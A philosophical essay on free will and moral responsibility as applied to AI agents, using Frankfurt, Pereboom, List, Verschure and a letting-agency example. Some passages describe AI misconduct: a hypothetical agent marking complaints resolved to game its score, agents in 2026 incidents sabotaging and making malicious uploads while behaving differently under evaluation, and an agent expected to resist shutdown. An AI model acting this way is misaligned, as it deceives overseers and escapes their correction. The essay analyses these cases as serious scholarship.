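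A critic could say that Jones might still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. So Frankfurt replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act and can tell from signs what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain to make him decide for it. But Jones decides for it on his own, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet it would be unreasonable to excuse him for that reason, because Black's presence made no difference to what happened.

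One reply, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the "flicker of freedom" response, is that Jones did have an alternative, though a slight one. Black needs some prior sign that Jones is about to decide otherwise, and Jones could have given that sign or not. But the sign can be as small as a twitch of the face, as in Frankfurt's own footnote, and it is hard to believe that Jones is responsible for his act because his face might have twitched differently.

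*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad one, and holds that anyone who starts from the commonsense principle has no good reason to give it up.

Even if the story refutes the principle, it doesn't show that responsibility can exist in a deterministic world. *Responsibility and Control* (1982), a paper that predates Fischer and Ravizza's book of the same name, makes this point. An incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt about Jones because Black plays no part in producing what Jones does, whereas the past and the laws of nature do produce it if determinism is true.

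The Jones case has a fairly exact machine version. A letting agency uses an AI agent to answer its email, and if the agent is about to send a tenant's home address to a stranger, a filter replaces the message with a refusal. A stranger asks for an address, the agent refuses by itself, and the filter does nothing. The agent could not have given out the address, but we can't judge from that whether it deserves credit for refusing. We would have to look at how it arrived at the refusal, just as we would with Jones.

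If Frankfurt is right, "it couldn't have done otherwise" is not a good reason to excuse either a person or a machine. If he is wrong, both need alternatives to be responsible, and we would need to know what counts as having an alternative.

### Nobody chooses how they start

Galen Strawson's "Basic Argument" would rule out responsibility whether or not determinism is true. He published versions of it in 1986 and 1994, and it runs roughly as follows:

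1. People do what they do, in the circumstances they are in, because of the way they are.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what they do, they must be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least in the mental respects that matter.
3. To be responsible for the way they are, they must have chosen to be that way, and chosen it for reasons.
4. But they chose for those reasons because of the way they already were, and they would have to be responsible for that too.
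5. This can't go back for ever, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

Suppose the woman in the park has a bad temper. If she could have worked on it years ago but didn't bother, that was because of how she was then, which came from her genes, her parents and her luck. If chance events played a part, they don't make her responsible, because she didn't choose those either.

For a machine the regress is much shorter. A language model didn't choose its training. If developers let an agent rewrite its own instructions or retrain itself, it would choose the changes using the weights from its earlier training. So if the argument succeeds, it rules out responsibility for the model and the woman equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry calls the view that creatures like us couldn't have free will in any possible world *impossibilism*, and lists Strawson among its defenders.

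Most people reject the second premise. It is plausible if "ultimately responsible" means fully deserving whatever one gets. Strawson explained the idea by asking whether it could be just to send some people to eternal torment in hell and others to heaven. Letting agents and courts don't need anything so strong. A court asks whether the woman knew what she was doing and could control herself, not whether she made her own character. Strawson's father, P. F. Strawson, doubted that any general theory about determinism could or should make people give up resentment. But if we accept the weaker kind of responsibility for humans, we have to accept it for machines too, and can't use the regress to excuse a machine that meets the ordinary conditions.

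### A model that can accept or refuse

Language models may seem to escape the original objection because the same prompt often produces different answers. The mechanism behind this variation is simple enough to work through by hand.

A man writes to the letting agency. He says that he is a tenant's brother, and asks for her new address so that he can send her a birthday present. Imagine that the model has only two possible replies, "accept" and "refuse", and gives them scores of 2 and 1. (A real model scores many thousands of word fragments, one step at a time.) The program turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called *softmax*, which includes a setting T, the *temperature*:

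P(accept) = e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + e^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, P(accept) is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for "refuse". The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts if it is below 0.73. If the draw is 0.62, the man gets the address, and if it is 0.85, he doesn't. As T approaches zero, P(accept) approaches 1, and the program almost always takes the reply with the highest score.

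The warmer setting does not seem to give the model any more choice than the colder one. Across a hundred identical emails at a temperature of 1, the model would give out the address about 73 times. The man, the tenant and the model's view of them would be the same every time, and only the number drawn would distinguish those 73 replies from the rest. Computers also usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value, so the same starting value would produce the same answer. In that case, the warmer setting is as determined as the colder one.

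Now suppose the man's email also mentions that his sister moved to get away from him. The model's scores change to 1 for "accept" and 3 for "refuse". The table gives the probability that he gets the address.

| Temperature | First email | Email that mentions why she moved | Difference the new fact makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

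The reason against sending the address has the most effect when the model's choice involves no chance. When the model samples its output at a temperature of 1, it strongly favors refusing but still sends the address about one time in eight.

The colder setting isn't always more sensitive. If a weaker reason had moved the scores only from 2 and 1 to 2 and 1.9, the cold model would still accept every time, while the warm one would refuse nearly half the time instead of about a quarter. But the man writes only once, and the draw decides the answer he gets. A person can sensibly toss a coin when the reasons balance, and she is then responsible for leaving the decision to chance. Here the operator set the temperature, so it was the operator who left the decision to chance.

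So neither temperature setting adds control. Any control the model has lies in how its scores depend on the facts, and a temperature near zero only stops chance from interfering with it. If sending the address to a stalker has the highest score, the model will send it every time at that temperature.

The same point comes up in the debate about human freedom. Potter and Mitchell argued in 2025 that free will depends on a universe that isn't deterministic. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on their paper, replies that on their own account an organism has to constrain the chance events inside it to have control, so those events can't make its choices any more up to the organism.

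### Keshet's case that sampling is not choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, uses the mechanics of sampling in a broader argument against machine responsibility. Keshet holds that responsibility requires an agent who commits itself to what it does. A man who deliberately deceives a friend has committed himself to a course of action, which he can later defend or take back, unlike a man who knocks a child over during an epileptic seizure.

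Commitment requires an agent to be able to take its acts as its own. Its thoughts must also be about things in a way that means something to the agent itself, which Keshet calls *intrinsic intentionality*. A thermometer's reading of 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but only because people read it that way, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. Random draws vary a model's output without making that output the model's own, and methods that have a model write out several lines of reasoning and pick one only add more statistical selection.

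He doesn't rely on determinism. He says his account is consistent with compatibilism, and that language models fail even the compatibilist's test because statistical correlations rather than reasons govern their behaviour.

Keshet is right about sampling, and the table shows why. The best functionalist reply is that he has looked for choice in the wrong place. Nobody looks for human choice in the random firing of single neurons. If a language model chooses anything, it does so in the process that made "refuse" score higher once the email revealed why the sister had moved. Anyone who says this process is not a response to reasons because it is statistical assumes what Keshet has to prove. A process can consist of learned correlations at one level of description and be a response to reasons at another. Whether it is a response to reasons depends on whether the right facts change the output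 in the right way over a wide enough range, which researchers can test.

Part of Keshet's evidence is also out of date. He writes that models learn only from text that people have written and never sample their own outputs in training. That is true of next-word training but not of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers. This weakens the argument that nothing in a model's training could tie its words to anything beyond patterns in human text, though it doesn't prove that the model's states mean anything to it.

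Keshet has a better example. A model may tell one user that people ought to keep their promises and then write another a justification for breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. A functionalist should take this seriously, since on any theory a commitment must affect later conduct. But the example counts only against models that behave this way, not against every system that generates text by sampling. Suppose the letting agency's AI agent had recorded its promise to keep the tenant's address private, checked later requests against that note, and treated any lapse as something to report and correct. Keshet would say that the notes still mean nothing to the agent, but that objection no longer depends on sampling or determinism.

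### List's test for free will

The philosopher Christian List thinks that a machine could have free will in the same sense as people do. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action that it could take.
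- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Like Frankfurt, he could have dropped the second condition, that an agent must have real alternatives. He keeps it because people ordinarily think a free choice requires more than one open option, and because critics accuse theories without it of weakening the concept of free will. He reports that almost 60 per cent of philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists, but a compatibilist who requires real alternatives has to explain how a deterministic program can have any.

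List's answer is that "possible" means different things at different levels of description. If the letting agency's agent runs with no randomness and we describe it down to the last bit, including the exact wording of the email, only one reply is possible. We can also describe it as we would a colleague, by saying that it believes the man is probably the tenant's brother, wants to be helpful, and is wary of giving out addresses. Many exact internal states fit that description. Some lead to "accept" and others to "refuse", so at this level both are possible. List thinks this is the level that matters for free will, because it is the one at which we explain what agents do.

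He tests the third condition with two counterfactuals. The agent would not have acted without the intention, and it would act the same way if it had the intention in other similar circumstances. The second counterfactual counts further against sampling, because an agent that has "decided" to protect the tenant but still sends out her address one time in eight meets it only loosely.

The weakest part of List's theory is its idea of possibility. A forecaster who knows only the rough pressure map may find it possible that a storm will turn north and possible that it will turn south, but the storm has no choice. List can answer that a storm isn't an agent, so it fails his first condition. That is fair, but it means that alternatives of his kind are easy to come by, and that his theory relies almost entirely on agency to exclude cases like the storm. They are also not the alternatives that many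 incompatibilists want. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, incompatibilists typically require the ability to act otherwise while all the physical facts stay the same. List's agent doesn't have that ability, but on his theory people don't need it either.

He answers demands like Galen Strawson's by pointing out that a judge who treats free will as a condition of guilt doesn't ask whether the accused controlled the whole process that formed his character. If she did, she could never convict anyone, and the idea of free will couldn't help her distinguish a planned crime from one committed while sleepwalking.

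Free will in this sense isn't enough for responsibility. List says great apes plausibly have it but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. He thinks corporations arguably have free will as well.

### Martela's two agents

List deliberately leaves open whether any existing AI system has free will. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher in Finland, applied List's conditions in 2025 and concluded that some do. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two cases. Voyager is a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik is a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft. Martela holds that both have goals, make genuine choices and control what they do, and that his conclusion applies broadly to current agents that run on language models.

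He argues that we have to assume these agents have free will to understand them and predict what they will do, and that if we have to assume it, they have it. He calls this *functional* free will. List objects to the adjective because it suggests a lesser kind of free will. On List's theory there is only one kind, and it belongs to agents, not to the physics underneath.

The most doubtful step is the inference from "we have to explain it this way" to "it has free will". The assumptions we have to make depend partly on us, so Martela's version has the same defect as Sullins's test for intentional behaviour. An agent could lose its free will just because researchers found an easier way to predict it. List tries to avoid this by treating a good explanation as evidence of agency, just as the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence of gravity. That is an improvement, but evidence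 can be weak, and part of the evidence here is just that the alternative explanation is too long for us to use.

List thinks chess programs, like thermostats, lack free will, because we can describe a chess program as a function that takes each position to the next move, without mentioning choice. But we can describe a language model in the same way, as a function from the text so far (and a random number) to the next word. And someone who wants to guess a strong chess program's next move does much better by asking what it is trying to achieve than by tracing its code. If practical necessity gives Voyager free will, it seems to give the chess program free will too, which List thinks would be absurd.

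The drone is also weaker evidence than Voyager, since it is fictional and can do whatever its inventor says it can.

Martela calls free will a necessary but not sufficient condition of moral responsibility. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he compares an AI drone to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible, and he says that the drone's developer likewise carries the main responsibility. The comparison supports his claim that free will isn't sufficient, since hardly anybody thinks a dog is morally responsible for a bite, even though it passes his test for free will at least as easily as the drone does.

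### Where a person and a machine still differ

A woman working in the letting agency's office in place of the AI agent could read the same email and also refuse. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1800 would have fixed her refusal as firmly as the machine's. If determinism is false, there may be chance in her brain, but there can be chance in the machine too. Determinism alone therefore can't be what makes her responsible and the machine not.

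Other differences between the employee and the agent might affect whether each is responsible. She would probably have noticed the detail about the move even in the tenth paragraph, whereas the models in the 2025 tests often missed such details. She remembers promising the tenant to keep the address private and regards the promise as her own, whereas another copy of the agent may never have read the note. She took the job for her own purposes and can quit if the company tells her to hand out addresses. She can imagine the tenant opening the door and feel sick at the thought. If she did send the address, the tenant could confront her, and she could be ashamed.

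Her genes, her upbringing and the state of the world in 1800 may well explain all these facts about her. The facts would still be true of her, and most of them would still not apply to the machine in the example.

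## Whose goals a machine pursues

An employee at a letting agency and the agency's AI agent might refuse to give out a tenant's address in almost the same words. But the employee took the job for her own reasons, whereas the agency gave the agent its task and a developer trained it to be wary of such requests. Many people conclude that any credit or blame for what the agent does belongs to the agency and the developer, not to the agent.

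In that simple form, the argument would excuse too many people. A soldier who shells a village on his commander's orders can still be to blame. The woman's employer also gave her the goal of answering email. Unlike the agent, she has values by which she can judge the job. But her parents taught her some of those values, so the argument needs an account of when values that came from elsewhere count as someone's own.

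### Plum's murder and Ernie's zygote

The best-known argument about implanted motives comes from the philosopher Derk Pereboom, who thinks nobody deserves blame in the sense most people have in mind. In each of his four cases, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. Plum approves of the motive he acts on, and he would have held back if his reasons had been different enough. Only the source of his selfish reasoning varies between cases. The last column of the table gives the closest parallel in the history of an AI agent.

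| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | Closest thing for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that alters his brain just before he thinks about White | Someone slips an instruction into the agent's input just before it decides |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | A developer lists traits and trains the model until it shows them |
| 3 | His community trained him rigorously when he was too young to resist | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the ones they like |
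| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world | The model picks up attitudes from text whose writers had no plans for it |

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then finds no difference between each case and the next that could make Plum responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case, which is everyone's situation if determinism is true. He thinks this is because causes beyond Plum's control determine what Plum does in all four cases.

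Alfred Mele's zygote case involves no button or training. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out how to assemble a zygote (a fertilised egg) so that it will grow into Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man who will deliberate and decide to bring the event about. Nobody interferes with him afterwards. If the origin of his zygote means that Ernie isn't responsible, it is hard to see why anyone else in that universe would be, since their zygotes and circumstances determined their actions just as fully. Mele doesn't claim that this refutes compatibilism.

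The delivery robot resembles Ernie because its engineer can calculate that a collision weight of 500 will send it through the square. The developer of a language model can't predict what it will write to a particular tenant next year. But the designer's foresight can't be what excuses Ernie. If it were, the language model would be a better candidate for blame than the robot simply because its developer understands it less. Pereboom also thinks foresight is irrelevant, because Plum would be no more responsible if the neuroscientists' equipment had come about by chance.

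The philosopher Michael McKenna suggests running the argument backwards. It isn't obvious that an ordinary adult in a deterministic world is never responsible. If nothing important changes between that case and the first, it isn't obvious that Plum is blameless in the first case either. On this "hard-line" reply, having a designer would not by itself excuse a machine. The alternative is to find an important difference between the cases.

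### Approving of one's own motives

Frankfurt's 1971 theory leads to the hard line. It holds that an addict takes a drug freely if she wants to have the desire that moves her to take it. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, and a *second-order desire* is a desire about one's desires. Someone has a *second-order volition* if she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her. The woman in the office wants to look at her phone while a tenant is talking, but she wants to act on her wish to be polite instead. Frankfurt calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a *wanton*, and he counts animals and very young children as wantons.

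Frankfurt later held that how someone came to have her desires and volitions makes no difference to her responsibility. He accepted that a manipulator could give someone a whole new character, and that she would then be responsible for what she did with it. The most troubling consequence is that Plum could be responsible even in the first case.

On Frankfurt's theory, it doesn't matter that a model's values come from training, but the model would still need second-order volitions. Suppose the letting agency's agent tends to agree with whoever is writing to it, because the people who rated its answers in training liked agreement. To have a second-order volition, it would have to want a different motive to guide its replies. One sign would be that it noticed the tendency, checked its drafts for flattery and rewrote them without anyone asking. Writing "I value honesty" would not be enough. Someone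 who doubts that the agent has desires at all will say that it isn't even a wanton, since a wanton has desires.

The main difficulty with the theory is that people can approve of terrible motives. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to be just like his father. He is entirely content with the kind of man he is, so he passes Frankfurt's test. Wolf thinks he still isn't responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, report that some philosophers reject theories like Frankfurt's for a related reason, because people can, on reflection, endorse values that came from oppression.

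Wolf's condition is more useful for assessing machines than Frankfurt's. A developer could train a model to approve of nearly anything, so its approval shows little. Researchers can test whether the model can recognise what is wrong with its own values, which is a matter of its responsiveness to moral reasons.

### Acquiring motives in the right way

Other philosophers think it matters how an agent came to have its values. Mele gives the example of Beth, a philosophy teacher with plenty of interests outside work. Her dean wants her to be as driven as her colleague Ann, and has brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now works just as hard as Ann and approves of doing so. Mele says that her new values aren't autonomously hers, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life.

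Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that if history matters in the way Mele claims, a robot could have every capacity that moral agency usually requires and still not be responsible, because being engineered undermines its autonomy.

But a process can bypass an agent's capacities only if the agent already has them. Beth had values of her own and could have weighed the dean's proposal. A newborn baby and an untrained language model have no such capacities to bypass. Later stages of training are more like Beth's case, because the model can by then discuss reasons for and against a value, but training just adjusts its weights until it gives the preferred answers. Hakli and Mäkelä also compare robots with human groups. A corporation is a useful test because its founders wrote down its purpose before it did anything, which resembles engineering. People still blame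 corporations, perhaps because the members can later argue about the purpose and change it.

Fischer and Ravizza, who require the mechanism behind an act to be the agent's *own*, explain ownership as *taking responsibility* for the mechanism. This has three parts:

- The agent sees itself as the source of its behaviour, so that its choices make a difference in the world.
- It accepts that it is a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude.
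- It holds these views because of appropriate evidence.

A child learns to take responsibility gradually. She pushes her brother, he cries, her father tells her off, and in time she comes to think that she caused the crying and that the telling-off was fair. Plum never takes responsibility in this way for the process that the neuroscientists trigger in the first case. If they also implanted the belief that he was a fair target for blame, that belief wouldn't rest on appropriate evidence.

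An awkward result is that someone who sincerely believes that nobody deserves blame, as Pereboom does, might not be responsible for anything.

A language model could easily say that it takes responsibility, and chatbots often apologise. The third part, basing that claim on evidence, is the hard one. If training produced the apology, the model would apologise whether or not it was at fault. An agent might come closer if it kept records of what it did, learned from them that a tenant had come to harm, traced the harm to its own decision, and handled later requests differently. It would also have to reject blame when the records showed that someone else had made the mistake. An agent that starts each conversation with no record of the last one has no evidence on which to base a view of its own responsibility.

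### Whether upbringing is different in kind

Parents choose a great deal for their children, but they can't start again with an identical child, whereas a developer can train a model, test it, discard it and train another. Children also resist. They get hungry and bored, make friends their parents dislike, and often reject what they learned at home.

In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (2026), the neuroscientist Paul Verschure makes a similar point against Pereboom. He says that Pereboom's third case assumes an outdated theory in which conditioning instils behaviour in a passive organism. Research since the psychologist Edward Tolman has shown that what an organism learns depends on its own history and state. Verschure concludes that the agent itself makes a difference, and that Pereboom's argument merely assumes it does not.

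Pereboom's argument, however, doesn't require Plum to be passive. He can accept that Plum's curiosity and temper affected which lessons stuck, and reply that Plum didn't choose those traits either. Verschure's point also applies to some machines. In reinforcement learning, a score can only strengthen an answer the model has produced, so what the model learns depends partly on what it was already inclined to do. If a learner's contribution is enough to make the results its own, then a trained model's values are to some extent its own too.

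So the two processes seem to differ in degree, though the difference is large. Parents who controlled everything a child heard, and punished every answer they disliked, would be doing something close to training. Most people would doubt that the child's opinions were her own, but they wouldn't excuse her from everything. They would still blame a woman raised in a sect for stealing from a neighbour if she knew stealing was wrong.

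### The case that present systems lack autonomy

Formosa and colleagues argue that today's AI systems lack even basic agency. A bacterium constantly adjusts to its surroundings to stay alive, whereas an AI system optimises outcomes that someone specified in advance. They attribute the system's apparent pursuit of a goal to its design.

Their main argument concerns *personal autonomy*, the kind that some mature adults have in full. It has an authenticity condition, which is that the agent's values and desires are genuinely its own and don't result from manipulation or oppression. It also has a competency condition, which covers skills such as reflecting critically on one's values, and attitudes such as self-respect and self-trust. From these, Formosa and colleagues draw three requirements:

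- *Setting one's own goals*, which includes generating, changing and ranking them.
- *Genuine choice* among worthwhile options. They borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, of a man stuck in a pit who can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.
- *Critical reflection* on one's guiding values, with the ability to change them.

They conclude that current systems fail all three. A model can write "I respect myself", but they say it can't develop self-respect because it has no real understanding of itself. They add that in many ways these systems resemble people who grew up under strong oppressive socialisation, since the systems' values were imposed by others and the systems can't critically revise them.

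Part of this case has dated quickly. Formosa and colleagues describe language models as static and mainly reactive, which fits a chatbot better than an agent that works through a long task and keeps notes on its mistakes. Their claim that models can't critically revise imposed values is more important, but they argue for it without reporting an experiment. The comparison with oppressed people is also weaker than it seems, because oppression can make someone less autonomous without making her unfit for blame, as with the woman from the sect. Responsibility requires less than full personal autonomy, a standard many adults would not meet.

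Formosa and colleagues think a future artificial system without consciousness might have a limited form of moral agency if it could identify and weigh moral considerations across a wide range of new cases.

### Goals within goals

A related argument concerns the goals that an AI agent sets while it works. If the letting agency tells its agent to deal with a complaint about a broken boiler, the agent may decide to look up the tenancy, find an engineer and book a visit. The argument is that these goals, though they look like the agent's own, mean nothing apart from the agency's goal. The agent would have no reason to book anyone if nobody wanted the boiler fixed.

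This is true of most sub-goals, including human ones. An employee who books the engineer doesn't care about the booking for its own sake. But she has her own reasons for doing what the agency wants, such as earning her wages or feeling sorry for the tenant. The agent's reasons seem to end with the instruction, or with whatever its training rewarded.

An agent can satisfy a human's measure without achieving the human's goal, and the argument overlooks this. Suppose an agency scores its artificial agent by the number of tenant complaints marked "resolved", and the agent marks a complaint resolved without calling anyone. Neither the agency nor the tenant wanted that. Marking the complaint resolved makes sense only as a way to raise the score, so it serves the agency's measure and defeats the agency's goal. The agent still didn't choose its own goal, but "it only does what people want" is the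 wrong description, and anyone investigating would have to look at what the agent was actually pursuing.

### Autonomous or morally responsive

The philosopher Zacharus Gudmunsen argues that machines tend to be either autonomous or responsive to moral reasons, but not both. Gudmunsen imagines a "Moral Decision Machine" that responds to moral reasons as competently as people do, but only by deferring to others. Such deference may be incompatible with responsible moral agency because the machine's moral responses aren't authentically its own.

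Existing machines fit the pattern fairly well. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself works out its own strategies, none of which involve moral considerations. A chatbot responds to moral considerations because people supplied the moral content through their writing and ratings.

The pattern is also weakest in language models. Deferring usually means adopting someone's verdict on the case at hand. If a model learned from examples about ramps and lifts, and then objected to a new queueing system that deaf tenants couldn't use, it would have nobody's verdict on queueing systems to adopt. Similarly, we don't say that a grown woman defers to her father whenever she applies something he taught her to a case he never considered.

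The developer's power to retrain the model if it reaches a conclusion the company dislikes does not mean that the model ultimately defers to the company. Until the developer uses that power, it is like Black's in Frankfurt's story and plays no part in how the model reaches its conclusions.

### Verschure's six capacities

Verschure tries to make the disputed notion of autonomy measurable. In two linked papers in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, he replaces free will with *Responsible Autonomy*, a set of six capacities that come in degrees. Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* illustrates them with someone who finds a lost wallet on the way to work. The table sets that example beside Verschure's view of current AI, which he calls a diagnosis, not a benchmark result.

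| Capacity | The person with the wallet | Current AI, according to Verschure |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagines the absent owner worrying | Works with learned representations, but training has frozen them |
| Endogenous drive | Considers her own need to get to work on time | People supply its objectives |
| Leeway | Thinks of several things to do, some of them new to her | Draws its options from human data, and sampling adds only luck |
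| Normative self-governance | Works out what others expect and doesn't keep the money | Conforms to norms that it can't revise |
| Diachronic integrity | Stays true to a long-standing commitment to honesty | Has a longer memory, but no lasting commitment that resists distraction |
| Experiential ownership | Recognises the choice as hers | Doesn't compare what it intended with what happened, using a model of itself |

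Verschure (2026), in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, gives each capacity a formula. Ownership, for example, combines two kinds of error:

ownership = (1 − κ) × intention credit + κ × control credit

Intention credit falls as the agent drifts from its goal, and control credit falls as the results of its movements differ from its predictions. Each is 1 while the error stays within the agent's usual tolerance. Beyond that, the credit is the tolerance divided by the error. The weight on control, κ, is 1 divided by the number of steps left to the goal, so control counts for more near the end. If the woman is two steps from handing in the wallet, κ is 0.5. If she is still on course but her hand misses by twice her usual tolerance, her ownership score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

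His proposed tests, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA), start by assuming that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. The tester interferes with the mechanism behind each capacity. If the system has the capacity, a specific internal quantity should change before its behaviour does. Good behaviour without that change counts as mimicry. Companies rarely allow access to a system's internals, so another version tests the system from the outside, for instance by putting it in a situation designed to create conflict. If the tester can't observe enough to decide, the result is "not identified".

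Much of this is still theory. The older theory of the brain that Verschure builds on has led to more than 370 studies, by his count, and to rehabilitation methods for stroke patients. One finding bears on ownership. When researchers enhanced the movements of patients' weakened arms in line with what the patients intended, the patients used those arms more and still regarded the movements as entirely their own. But nobody has shown that all six capacities are necessary, or that together they are enough. No system has been through the full set of tests, and nobody has built the architecture to his specification.

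He applied the outside version to two AI security incidents of 2026. He found the agents deficient in drive, self-governance and ownership, and listed the other three capacities as "not identified". He concluded that the agents acted as proxies for people and that the failures were human.

His evidence on drive is that agents facing an unsolvable task judged their own usefulness to be "near zero", so no action, even sabotaging themselves, could leave them worse off. On self-governance, he points out that the agents behaved much less harmfully when the scenario was clearly real, and that malicious uploads stopped altogether. He concludes that they were following the cues of an evaluation and had no norm of their own.

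That evidence is also consistent with moral responsiveness, since a morally responsive agent would behave better when the victims are real. Whether anyone can get hurt is morally relevant, and people who would never steal a car will steal one in a video game. Verschure's reading may still be correct, since some harmful behaviour remained in the real scenarios. To tell the two readings apart, researchers would have to vary whether people could be harmed while keeping the signs of an evaluation the same.

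The requirement of a drive is also open to dispute. Verschure uses "drive" to mean needs that an agent must meet to keep itself going, so a system that pursues a reward someone else supplied doesn't qualify, however clever it is. But evolution supplied human needs too, though nobody had to intend them. Verschure also says that institutions lack this striving, although he thinks that groups can realise the six capacities collectively. If drive is strictly necessary, a corporation would seem to escape responsibility for its pollution.

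He concedes that a manipulated or indoctrinated agent could pass his tests, because they measure whether an agent can govern itself, not how it got its norms. JoJo might pass them too. But Pereboom's cases are about how the agent got its norms.

### Values that a model is meant to endorse

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and values it wants them to have and which it uses in training. The document gives reasons for most of its requests, because Anthropic hopes Claude will recognise the values as its own. Anthropic makes roughly the compatibilist's point that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hopes that Claude's actions can still express values that Claude endorses on reflection. It also acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it doesn't treat that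 endorsement as strong evidence that the values are right.

This is close to Frankfurt's condition and faces the same objections. Formosa and colleagues would say that a value doesn't become authentic because the people who imposed it also explained it. Verschure says of alignment training in general that "conformity is not self-governance", and an agent that has absorbed good explanations may still be conforming. The experiments on models' written reasoning are another reason for caution, since what a model says about its motives is often incomplete.

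Giving reasons does matter in one way, because a model that understands them should notice when they are bad. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on versions of such a document in which one value is indefensible, such as caring less about tenants who pay low rents, but is justified as fluently as the others. If the copies endorsed that value as warmly as the rest, their endorsement would only reflect the training. If they picked it out and objected, using the rest of what they had learned, they would be doing something JoJo can't.

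However, a developer may not want a model to have full control over its goals. The constitution, for now, places not undermining human oversight above Claude's own broader ethical judgement, and it sets some limits that no argument is supposed to change. Verschure reaches a similar position. He expects that an agent which passed his tests might resist being switched off, because it would treat the switch as a threat to its survival. He therefore proposes that whoever deploys it should build in a way to stop it and a few norms that it can't unlearn. A machine built along these lines would have some goals that others had deliberately prevented it from revising.

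## Whether a moral agent must be conscious

The woman in the letting agency's office may feel sick at the thought of a stalker finding the tenant, but the AI agent that answers the same emails may feel nothing. Many philosophers think that a lack of feeling would by itself stop it from being a moral agent, however well it handles the emails and wherever its goals came from.

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from *access consciousness*, which a mental state has if its content is available for reasoning and for guiding action. A woman who burns her hand needs access consciousness to report the burn and decide to run the tap. The pain she feels is phenomenal. Semler, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller all allow that a machine might be a moral agent, and they accept that it would need access consciousness. The dispute is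 about whether it would also need phenomenal consciousness.

### Deliberating and understanding

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from two conditions for moral agency, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, and states neither in terms of consciousness. Free choice requires at least that the agent directly causes its own behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him helplessly angry, the man hasn't freely chosen what he does next. Knowing right from wrong includes recognising which facts make a moral rule apply. Someone who knows that it is wrong to harm innocent people must also be able to see that firing a loaded gun at a person's head breaks that rule.

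Himma then argues that each condition presupposes consciousness, because only a conscious being can deliberate and understand. This fits our experience, since people who agonise over a hard choice are always conscious of doing so. But deliberation also has a function, which is to compare options and choose between them on the basis of reasons, and Himma needs to show that this can't be done without conscious experience.

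People sometimes act well without consciously deliberating. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller mention someone who sees a drowning child and jumps in without thinking. Himma could reply that the rescuer is still a conscious being, which is a good reply to many examples in this debate. Semler distinguishes the claim that an agent needs consciousness to *exercise* moral agency on a particular occasion from the claim that it needs consciousness to *have* moral agency at all. Absent-minded drivers and impulsive rescuers count only against the first claim.

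Himma also thinks it is irrational to praise or censure anything that can't feel pride or shame. Whether he is right depends on what praise and blame are for.

### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a *zombie* is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences. It complains about the cold without feeling cold. Philosophers use zombies to argue that consciousness is more than physical. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a being couldn't be a moral agent because it has no experiences. She thinks that algorithms behave like zombies in some ways, and that they aren't moral agents for the same reason.

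Her requirement is specifically sentience. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. It moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. The argument behind this goes roughly as follows:

1. To act for a moral reason, an agent must care about something, such as the woman's pain.
2. Only a being that can feel is able to care about anything.
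3. So the "values" of a being that feels nothing are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number beside each to show its weight.
4. So such a being can't act for moral reasons.

The third line describes the delivery robot and its collision weight almost exactly. But the robot also can't distinguish hip patients from other pedestrians, which would be enough to explain why it isn't considerate. So we can't learn from the robot whether the missing feeling matters. To find out, we would need a system that responds to the right facts across a wide range of cases and still feels nothing.

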